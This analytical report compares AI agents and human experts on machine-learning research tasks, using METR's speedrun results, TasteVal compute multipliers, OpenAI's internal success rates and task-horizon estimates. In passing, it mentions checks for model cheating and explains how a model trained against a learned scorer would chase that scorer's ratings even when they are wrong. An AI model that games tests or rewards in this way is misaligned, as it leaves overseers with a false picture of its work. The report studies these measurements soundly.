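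METR estimated that effort partly by interviewing two prolific contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. A language model's estimates for all the records, scaled up to match the contributors' figures, came to about 16 hours per percentage point. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost of a 1% improvement to $2,500.

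Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each worked alone, with 32 graphics processors and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it re-ran their solutions. In the same check, Opus 4.8 beat the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

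The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. The hours in this table are the expert labour that each sum would buy at $150 an hour.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (48 minutes) | $160 (about 1 hour) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (22 hours) | $2,300 (15 hours) |
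| $10,000 | $14,400 (96 hours) | $9,400 (63 hours) |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. In METR's suites, an error in human times shifts the horizon in proportion, but here it moves the point where the human and agent curves meet. If the agent's curve is almost flat, a small change in the human curve moves that point a long way. Although the 22-hour figure looks like a task horizon, it is therefore weak evidence about the length of machine-learning work that Opus 4.8 can do.

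The comparison was also hard for the agents because they started from code that specialists had spent an estimated 1,650 hours improving and that already contained some AI-generated improvements. A new project would offer more easy gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out soon afterwards.

### METR's results in late 2026

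In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Agents did much better here than in the early RE-Bench results. The finding is consistent with the NanoGPT results, because matching skilled people on a set task is easier than improving on the accumulated work of a competition's best contributors.

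The finding covers both coding and optimisation, so it helps in comparing the fields. If the optimisation tasks are a fair sample of research engineering, agents have reached the level of skilled people in both, which makes a large lag in machine learning less likely. But such a lag is still possible, because "match or beat" would also describe agents that only equal people at optimisation and are far ahead of them at coding.

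METR also uses a constrained version of the speedrun, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in its evaluations for developers. In September 2026, METR (2026) used it as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5. In a later summary for Anthropic's system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. A main reason was the model's strong performance on the speedrun, together with information from Anthropic.

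These evaluations compare models with each other on machine-learning work, so they show continuing progress in the field but not how a model would fare against an expert with the same budget. The evidence was also not fully independent, since Anthropic supplied part of it and could review and edit METR's draft.

### Eight hours with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6

In practice, researchers usually work with agents, and the two together may do better than either alone. METR's July note says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise. In a simpler pilot, published on November 30, METR compared people using a newer model with people using an older one.

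METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The task is typical of machine-learning research engineering. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

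The pilot assigned models to participants at random and gave everyone the same task. This is a strength of the design, because in an ordinary workplace the most capable researchers might choose the newest model, or people might save it for their hardest problems. But one script can't represent research engineering in general, and one model may happen to use a trick that suits that script.

Everyone in the pilot had a model, so the result doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also doesn't measure the models on their own. Suppose someone using Opus 4.6 spends six of the eight hours on work that a better model can speed up and two on work that it can't. If Fable 5 is 2.5 times faster at the first part, those six hours shrink to 2.4 and the total falls to 4.4 hours. The overall speedup would then be only 1.8-fold.

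A large saving in time can also come from a small difference in results. In the invented example, the agent's score rises by only about two percentage points between 4.4 and eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group's curve was similarly flat, a slightly better result early on would have been enough to save 3.6 hours. The speed-up can help estimate how much researchers' time a new model might save, but it can't be converted into a ratio of task horizons.

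The pilot also counted only active human time, although an agent or a training run can continue while its user does something else. Two participants who each work for eight hours may therefore use very different amounts of computing and agent time.

### A contest over 40 hours of computing

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The problems include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 processor and last up to 120 hours in total.

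The contest was partly a test of research judgement, because participants designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both people and models. The experts had capable AI help with the engineering but couldn't use AI for the design or interpretation.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that takes the expert 40, its multiplier is two. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. They count the full budget for the weaker attempt and only the time the stronger one needed to reach that score.

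| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Fable 5.1 (seven problems) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

An expert would have needed less than three hours of computing to match what o1 achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 needed the equivalent of about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. Its interval lies above one, which represents parity with experts, so chance in the choice of problems and runs is unlikely to explain its lead. The interval for Fable 5.1 includes one.

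Jaffe and Sherburn set a high standard for the models. For each problem, they compared a model's average result over six runs with the best attempt from at least two experts. They also checked for cheating and found none in the final submissions of the newest models, including Opus 5.5.

The models have an even greater advantage on cost. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so one expert's budget would pay for 32 attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents could do substantially better if they could spend as much as the experts.

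At the study's wage of $119 an hour, an expert's budget covers at most 77 hours of paid time. Experts may have spent much of that time waiting for training runs, and their final score depended on the computing limit as well as on their own work, so this figure does not show that Opus 5.5 has a 77-hour task horizon.

The use of a separate coding agent also makes it unclear whether the result applies to research engineering as a whole. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 write and run its own code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the separate agent. Doing the engineering itself seems to have made little difference, at least for this model, although the interval on the ratio between the two results runs from 0.69 to 1.67.

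All the problems could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it. Still, the drop suggests that a clear score accounts for some of the agents' success.

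The models had weaknesses in how they worked. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a structural component missing from the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

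*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from another evaluation, InnovationEval. An agent can outperform experts on well-defined research problems without being able to replace the whole research process.

### Two growth rates from the same runs

*TasteVal* covers models from 2023 to 2026. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later period. That interval includes the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report for METR's latest horizons, but this doesn't establish that AI is advancing at the same rate in machine-learning research and software.

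A second measure, the performance multiplier, gives a very different result. It compares final scores, regardless of how quickly a model reached them. A deliberately weak solution scores zero and the best expert's result scores one. The multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The two rates can both be correct because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert scores 1.0 after 40 hours of computing, and all scores rise by 0.1 each time the hours double. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours has a compute multiplier of two and scores 1.1 after 40 hours. A better model that reaches 1.0 after 10 hours has a compute multiplier of four and scores 1.2 after 40 hours. The compute multiplier has doubled, but the performance multiplier has risen by only 9%.

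The compute multiplier is closer to a task horizon because both express ability as a quantity of time. But the multiplier compares the computing needed to reach a given score, while a task horizon compares the lengths of different tasks, so similar doubling times are only suggestive. The change in pace also depends on *TasteVal*'s problems and budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different set could produce a different trend.

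### Do agents still gain as hours are added?

As METR points out, the curves for agents and people cross only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's. If agents kept improving as steadily as people, an agent that led early would never fall behind, and its expenditure horizon would be undefined.

Newer agents keep improving for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 of their 40 computing hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped early, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars.

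Steady gains per doubling of spending mean diminishing returns per dollar. If an agent saves an extra 0.2% with each doubling, going from $1,000 to $2,000 gains as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000. METR models human gains as a straight line, with another 1% saved for every $2,500 spent. A straight line eventually overtakes a curve like the agent's, however large the agent's early lead. But METR treats the line only as an approximation over a limited range, so it doesn't prove that people would overtake agents in the long run.

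The value of extra hours also depends on the kind of problem. *Infrathon* (2026) tested two agents, using Claude and Astra models, on speeding up the software that AI systems run on. The problems ranged from single operations to larger modules and whole systems. Each agent made either one long run or several short ones with the same total computing time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems.

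| Type of problem | Best of four short runs, relative to one long run | Share of the budget needed to reach 90% of the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 102.6% | 24.6% |
| Modules | 96.9% | 11.5% |
| Whole systems | 77.3% | 40.8% |

Four fresh starts did as well as one long run on operators, but on whole systems an agent needed time to build on its earlier work, and the short runs performed nearly a quarter worse. A contest with experts based only on small problems would therefore not show whether agents can sustain a long piece of engineering. Astra did better with one long run on all six problems, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

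A curve of score against time can be misleading if it comes from a single long run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) studied a machine-learning engineering agent under several time limits. Its performance rose steadily with the limit, but its score at a given moment depended on how long it had been told it would have. An agent given eight hours may explore more at first, so its score after two hours could be lower than if it had been given only two. A fair test at two hours needs separate two-hour runs, and the same is probably true for people.

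Agents may also leave time unused. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), which sets seven machine-learning problems with limits of 40 to 120 minutes, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used only about half of its time on average, while most other agents used nearly all of theirs. A low score under an equal time limit can therefore reflect stopping early as well as a lack of ability. METR's speedrun software prompted agents to continue for this reason.

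More computing time does not guarantee better results. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU hours each to train language models, and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the hours used and progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, yet people preferred its model to those from two agents that used about 1,000 each. Because some agents were better than others at choosing experiments, these results don't show that any one agent would have done as well with less time.

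## Success by task length in real research work at AI companies

In equal-time contests, people and agents try to improve a score on a prepared problem. A researcher at an AI company may instead write a two-line description of a task in a large private codebase and need a result that a colleague can use the same day. Success rates on such work indicate whether agents' results on prepared tasks carry over to real research work.

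OpenAI published success rates by task length in two posts, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The rates cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to coding agents, so they depend on the researchers' choices as well as the agents' ability.

### How OpenAI estimated time and success

For the September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to examine researchers' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken; nobody timed people doing them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

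Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably raises the agents' measured success rate, because tasks without a clear result tend to be harder for them. For example, if a fifth of the tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 20% of those, a measured rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 41%.

Human help also affects the success rates. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November rates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. OpenAI had also updated its method by then, so the two posts' rates don't form a single series. METR's agents also work without help, so the November rates are better to compare with its horizons.

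OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks include both machine-learning research engineering and other software work.

### A rough task horizon

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of a task horizon. The estimate is not OpenAI's, and it assumes that METR's success curve also describes delegated research work. Rearranging METR's formula gives:

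h = t × 2^(L/β)

Here L is the natural logarithm of the odds of success on tasks of length t. A success rate of 23% gives L = −1.21, and 46% gives L = −0.16. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between two and four hours is about 2.8 hours. METR's average slope of 0.6 then gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

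| Assumed slope (β) | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 min | 1 h 56 min | 2.0 months |
| 0.6 | 42 min | 2 h 20 min | 4.0 months |
| 1.0 | 1 h 13 min | 2 h 30 min | 6.7 months |

The March horizon and the doubling time depend heavily on the slope, but the October horizon hardly does, because 46% is already close to 50%.

The longer tasks provide some evidence about the slope. Their midpoint is twice that of the shorter tasks, so the drop in log-odds between the two groups equals the slope per doubling of task length. It was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, which average to 0.58, close to METR's 0.6. Using each month's slope gives horizons of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 12 minutes in October, and a doubling time of five months. Two success rates are weak evidence for a slope, but they make the extreme values in the table less likely.

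On this estimate, the horizon on OpenAI's delegated work grew at about the same rate as on METR's latest suite, where Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. But METR's best horizon, 27 hours, is nearly 12 times as long as OpenAI's 2 hours 20 minutes. That gap is 3.5 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at METR's rate.

The two horizons also come from different models. METR's 27 hours is the longest horizon among public models from any developer. OpenAI's October rate is an average over the models its researchers used that month, probably including some unreleased ones.

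### Tasks of "a few days"

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

A task that takes three eight-hour days is ten times as long as the estimated October horizon. With a slope of 0.6, agents would complete about 12% of such tasks without help, or 17% with October's flatter slope. These figures are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours, but they are hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of several days.

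The announcement is still compatible with the success rates. A system that completes one in eight three-day tasks can do such tasks, though not reliably. OpenAI's definition also covers only well-defined tasks and allows human direction, whereas the November rates exclude every task in which a person intervened.

### Monitoring training runs and writing serving code

Success varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

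If the tasks in both categories were equally long and the slope was 0.6, these rates would correspond to horizons about four doublings apart, or a factor of 16. Alternatively, agents could have the same horizon in both categories if monitoring tasks were 16 times shorter, for example 15 minutes instead of four hours. Probably both the horizons and the task lengths differ.

Monitoring is also hard to time. Someone who checks a training run every half hour for a day does perhaps an hour of work, so the human time could reasonably be estimated as an hour or a day.

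Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, attributes agents' low success rate on serving code to trouble with core software engineering. By that description, agents did better on a task specific to machine learning than on one closer to ordinary software. But serving code belongs partly to both fields, because it has to use specialised processors efficiently, as training code does, and fit into a large system that other people maintain.

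OpenAI staff also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. These declines suggest that agents handle much routine debugging, but they don't show how long the problems would have taken a person.

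These results make a single horizon for research engineering less useful, because an agent could be reliable enough to watch a training run overnight and still fail most requests to change the code that serves the finished model.

### What researchers choose to delegate

METR gives every agent the same tasks, whereas researchers at OpenAI choose what to delegate, and their choices changed quickly during 2026. In January, they used agents mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring, and researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks.

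By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Because use grew so much, the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated in October probably differed considerably from those they delegated in March.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, which could bias the growth estimate in either direction. The success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers handed over harder work as agents improved, and faster if they learned which tasks suit agents and how to describe them.

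Suppose, as an invented example, that every task of two to four hours is either routine or hard, and that two thirds of those delegated in March were routine. Two different changes in the mix could both produce the observed 46% in October:

| | Harder mix | Easier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Routine share in October | One half | Five sixths |
| October success on routine tasks | 60% | 51% |
| October success on hard tasks | 32% | 21% |
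| Observed October rate | 46% | 46% |
| October rate on March's mix | 51% | 41% |
| Doubling time on March's mix | 3.4 months | 5.0 months |

If the task mix became harder between March and October, agents improved faster than the observed rates imply, and if it became easier, they improved more slowly. OpenAI could settle this by running October's agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks.

Low success rates can also reflect how little of a researcher's time an attempt takes. The Rundown AI reports that for more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four. If it takes a researcher 15 minutes to describe a task and check the result, and a success saves three hours, delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds one in 12. A researcher who follows that rule will give agents many tasks that they will probably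 fail. As attempts take less of researchers' time, the average success rate on delegated work could fall even if agents improve.

The rates also exclude the work that researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning, for instance, made up very little of the agents' output. If researchers kept the tasks they thought agents would fail, success across all research work of the same length would be lower than 46%.

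### An insider's hours and a contractor's hours

METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code well. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to its own staff, they are not directly comparable with METR's times.

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an insider 2 hours 20 minutes would take a contractor between 12 and 42 hours. This range includes METR's 27 hours, so who does the work could explain the whole gap in level between OpenAI's data and METR's suite.

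The ratios come from a small set of issues at one organisation. The AI estimates of human time may reflect how long an outsider would take, and they may also be too long. On WeirdML, language models' estimates were three to eight times longer than the benchmark creator's. An error of that size would put OpenAI's real horizon below 50 minutes, measured by how long its own researchers would take.

A constant error of this kind wouldn't change the doubling time, so OpenAI's data are better evidence of how fast time horizons are growing than of how long they are, provided the mix of tasks didn't change too much.

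### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He compares horizons at 80% success, using OpenAI's November data and figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, he finds that the horizon predicted from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

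Naam also estimates from benchmarks that the best AI available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figure is plausible. Extending the line through OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, though this is far outside the two-to-eight-hour range those rates cover.

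Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work with people still involved. Because the finding on acceleration concerns the whole process, it is compatible with agents succeeding at many individual tasks and doesn't confirm a nine-minute horizon.

### Objections to the comparison

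One of the three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that his index may not be the ideal measure. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, into METR horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured directly. Because horizons grow exponentially, a modest error in the index or the conversion becomes a large error in hours.

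Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 look much too high as comparisons with METR's suite. The longest 50% horizon METR measured directly in November was 27 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours with a slope of 0.6. Naam's reconstruction gives almost five times that 80% horizon for September. His ratio of 33 is closer to METR's results. It implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, if he used the same 12 minutes for OpenAI in both comparisons, and a horizon of 5.4 hours would give a ratio of 27. However, 80% horizons are less reliable than 50% horizons.

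Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the gap when the benchmark figure belongs to the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't calculate an equivalent horizon for it.

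The third objection is that some tasks in real research work may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to use data that the agent has no permission to open. An agent would fail at these tasks however capable it was. METR's suites should contain few such tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in the suites.

Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. The next table shows the horizons with impossible tasks excluded, using OpenAI's October rates and assuming that the same share of tasks is impossible at every length.

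| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 12 min | 16 min |
| 20% | 4 h 5 min | 43 min |
| 40% | 7 h 22 min | 2 h 23 min |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible ones would be 2.7 times as long as it appears. If 40% were impossible, it would be nine times as long. Impossible tasks alone are therefore unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap.

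Multiplying the correction of 2.7 by the 5- to 18-fold difference between insiders and contractors reported by Kwa and colleagues gives a factor between 13 and 48. Because 33 falls within that range, agents could be just as good at OpenAI's research engineering as at METR's tasks and still appear 33 times worse. Neither correction was measured at OpenAI, so this shows only that the gap doesn't prove that agents perform worse on real work.

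Naam's practical point holds despite these objections. OpenAI's October rates imply that agents complete about 63% of one-hour tasks without help, whereas applying METR's 27-hour horizon directly to OpenAI's tasks would give an expected rate of nearly 95%. A forecast of how much research labour agents will replace has to use the lower rate, whatever the reason for it.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

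Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's success rates for March and October also suggest slow growth. Extending the lines through them gives 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, an increase of less than a third.

Over the same period, the 50% horizon, calculated the same way, grew by a factor of 2.6. The two results differ because the slope became flatter. Agents improved more on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four, so the line shows little improvement when extended to short tasks.

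That extension is sensitive to small errors in the success rates. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the slope would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 31 minutes, more than double the March figure. An error of four percentage points is plausible because an AI judges the outcomes. The slope would also flatten if a growing share of the tasks were impossible or speculative, and researchers who run many agents at once may well delegate more such tasks.

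The evidence that the gap is growing is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is large. At 50% success, where OpenAI's October data require almost no extrapolation, a doubling time of four or five months is hard to distinguish from METR's 3.6 months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure is a share of all work rather than a success rate at a given task length, so it can't be converted into a horizon.

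Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 on the company's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

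METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. If METR is right, agents already do enough useful research work to affect the pace of development, even though they fail many of the tasks that researchers delegate. But this evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

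The assessment does not give a task horizon because it measures progress in index points, which do not correspond to a fixed amount of human working time. Converting them into hours would require the same step as Naam's reconstruction and carry the same risk of turning a small error in the index into a large one in the horizon. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

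## Research tasks whose results are hard to score

In every domain, most measured horizons come from well-specified tasks. Research judgement is harder to test because few tasks that require it have answers a program can check.

### Slow feedback and costly rewards

An engineer can find out within minutes whether a change speeds up a training script, but a researcher who chooses a project may wait months for a result. A disappointing result doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the team ran the experiment badly, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have gone.

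Evaluators therefore depend on experts' opinions, which are expensive and often conflict. Developers have the same problem when they train models, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose training takes 100,000 attempts. Programs can score them in parallel, but an expert who spent half an hour on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A developer could train a second model to imitate the experts' verdicts, but the first model would then learn to produce whatever the second one scores highly, even when that score is wrong.

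Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, says the central question about METR's November results is how much progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. If it carries over poorly, agents could have long horizons on machine-learning engineering and still be little help in deciding which experiments to run.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

Research judgement, like answering questions about videos, may have no meaningful task horizon, because longer tasks may not be harder. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to notice that an experiment lacks a control group, and ten hours to tidy a dataset by hand. The ten-minute task is probably harder for an agent, because it draws on years of experience that the ten minutes don't include.

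When task length only weakly predicts success, the fitted horizon is almost arbitrary. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of ten-minute judgement tasks and 30% of ten-hour ones, and a later agent does 15 percentage points better on both. The fitted 50% horizon would move from below ten minutes to somewhere between ten minutes and ten hours.

| | Success at 10 minutes | Success at 10 hours | Slope (β) | Fitted 50% horizon |
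|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 40% | 30% | 0.07 | 14 seconds |
| Later agent | 55% | 45% | 0.07 | 77 minutes |

The horizon grows more than 300-fold, although the agent has improved only moderately. Both slopes are far below METR's cutoff of 0.25. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading any horizon alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, especially for new horizon benchmarks or when longer tasks are added to existing ones.

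Open-ended work also lacks a fixed length. A researcher could review the literature on a question in a day or in three months, and the longer review would be better. Evaluators have to choose a standard of quality before they can time anyone, and the horizon they measure depends on that standard.

### Messiness in METR's first suite

METR's earliest evidence on this kind of work comes from its 2025 horizon paper. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, and no supplied way to check an answer. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

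Each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Assuming METR's average slope of 0.6, a drop from 50% to 42% is equivalent to a time horizon about 30% shorter. If the relationship stayed linear, an agent with a 50% success rate on a task of average messiness would have a rate of about 3% on the least messy research paper, but no task in the suite was messy enough to test this.

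Agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy tasks. This suggests that time horizons on hard-to-score research tasks are shorter but growing at a similar rate, much as METR later found for computer use. But the newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, which could have widened the performance gap between messier and less messy tasks.

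### Code that passed the tests but wasn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR published a small comparison of automatic and human scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose maintainers had written tests for the finished work. The agent's code passed these tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code and judged that none of it could be merged into the projects without changes. Common faults included poor documentation, untidy formatting and a failure to write tests for the new code.

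With no successes in 18 tasks, the true success rate could be as high as about 15%. At a slope of 0.6, a fall from 38% to 15% corresponds to two doublings of task length, so human scoring would have cut the horizon on these tasks to a quarter or less. The original suite might have shown the same drop if people had judged its results.

Still, the rejected code was often close to acceptable. METR estimated that code that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task. An agent can therefore save much of the work even if it fails every task by the stricter standard. These were ordinary software tasks, so the weakness is not specific to machine learning.

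### METR's judgement exercises

The evaluation-design exercise in METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, comes closer to testing research judgement. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on, and separate strong models from weak ones.

According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can be acceptable enough to clear the bar without being useful to the staff.

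The change over the year is evidence of progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. They don't show how far the earlier models fell short, or how much better a model would have to be before METR adopted its designs. Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The other exercise asks models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments that METR used in September to test Opus 5.5. A program can compare a model's scores with people's ratings, so a developer could train models on those ratings. However, the training data would be limited to the arguments experts had time to read, and the models might learn the raters' habits instead of how to judge an argument.

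METR has seen a similar contrast within a single model. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centred on research and development. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which success measures and information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

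A later evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.1, included Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain but still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more simply, by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

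Random guessing would match half the labels, so the raw percentages understate the difference. METR's correction for guessing converts a score of 60% to a real success rate of 20%, and 77% to 54%. The labels are also open to dispute, since the human figure implies that people would disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

If each pair counts once, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model's score was at the edge of that range, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. Among ten independent guessers, at least one would reach 60% about a third of the time. The evidence for a gap between models and people is therefore stronger than the evidence that any model does better than guessing.

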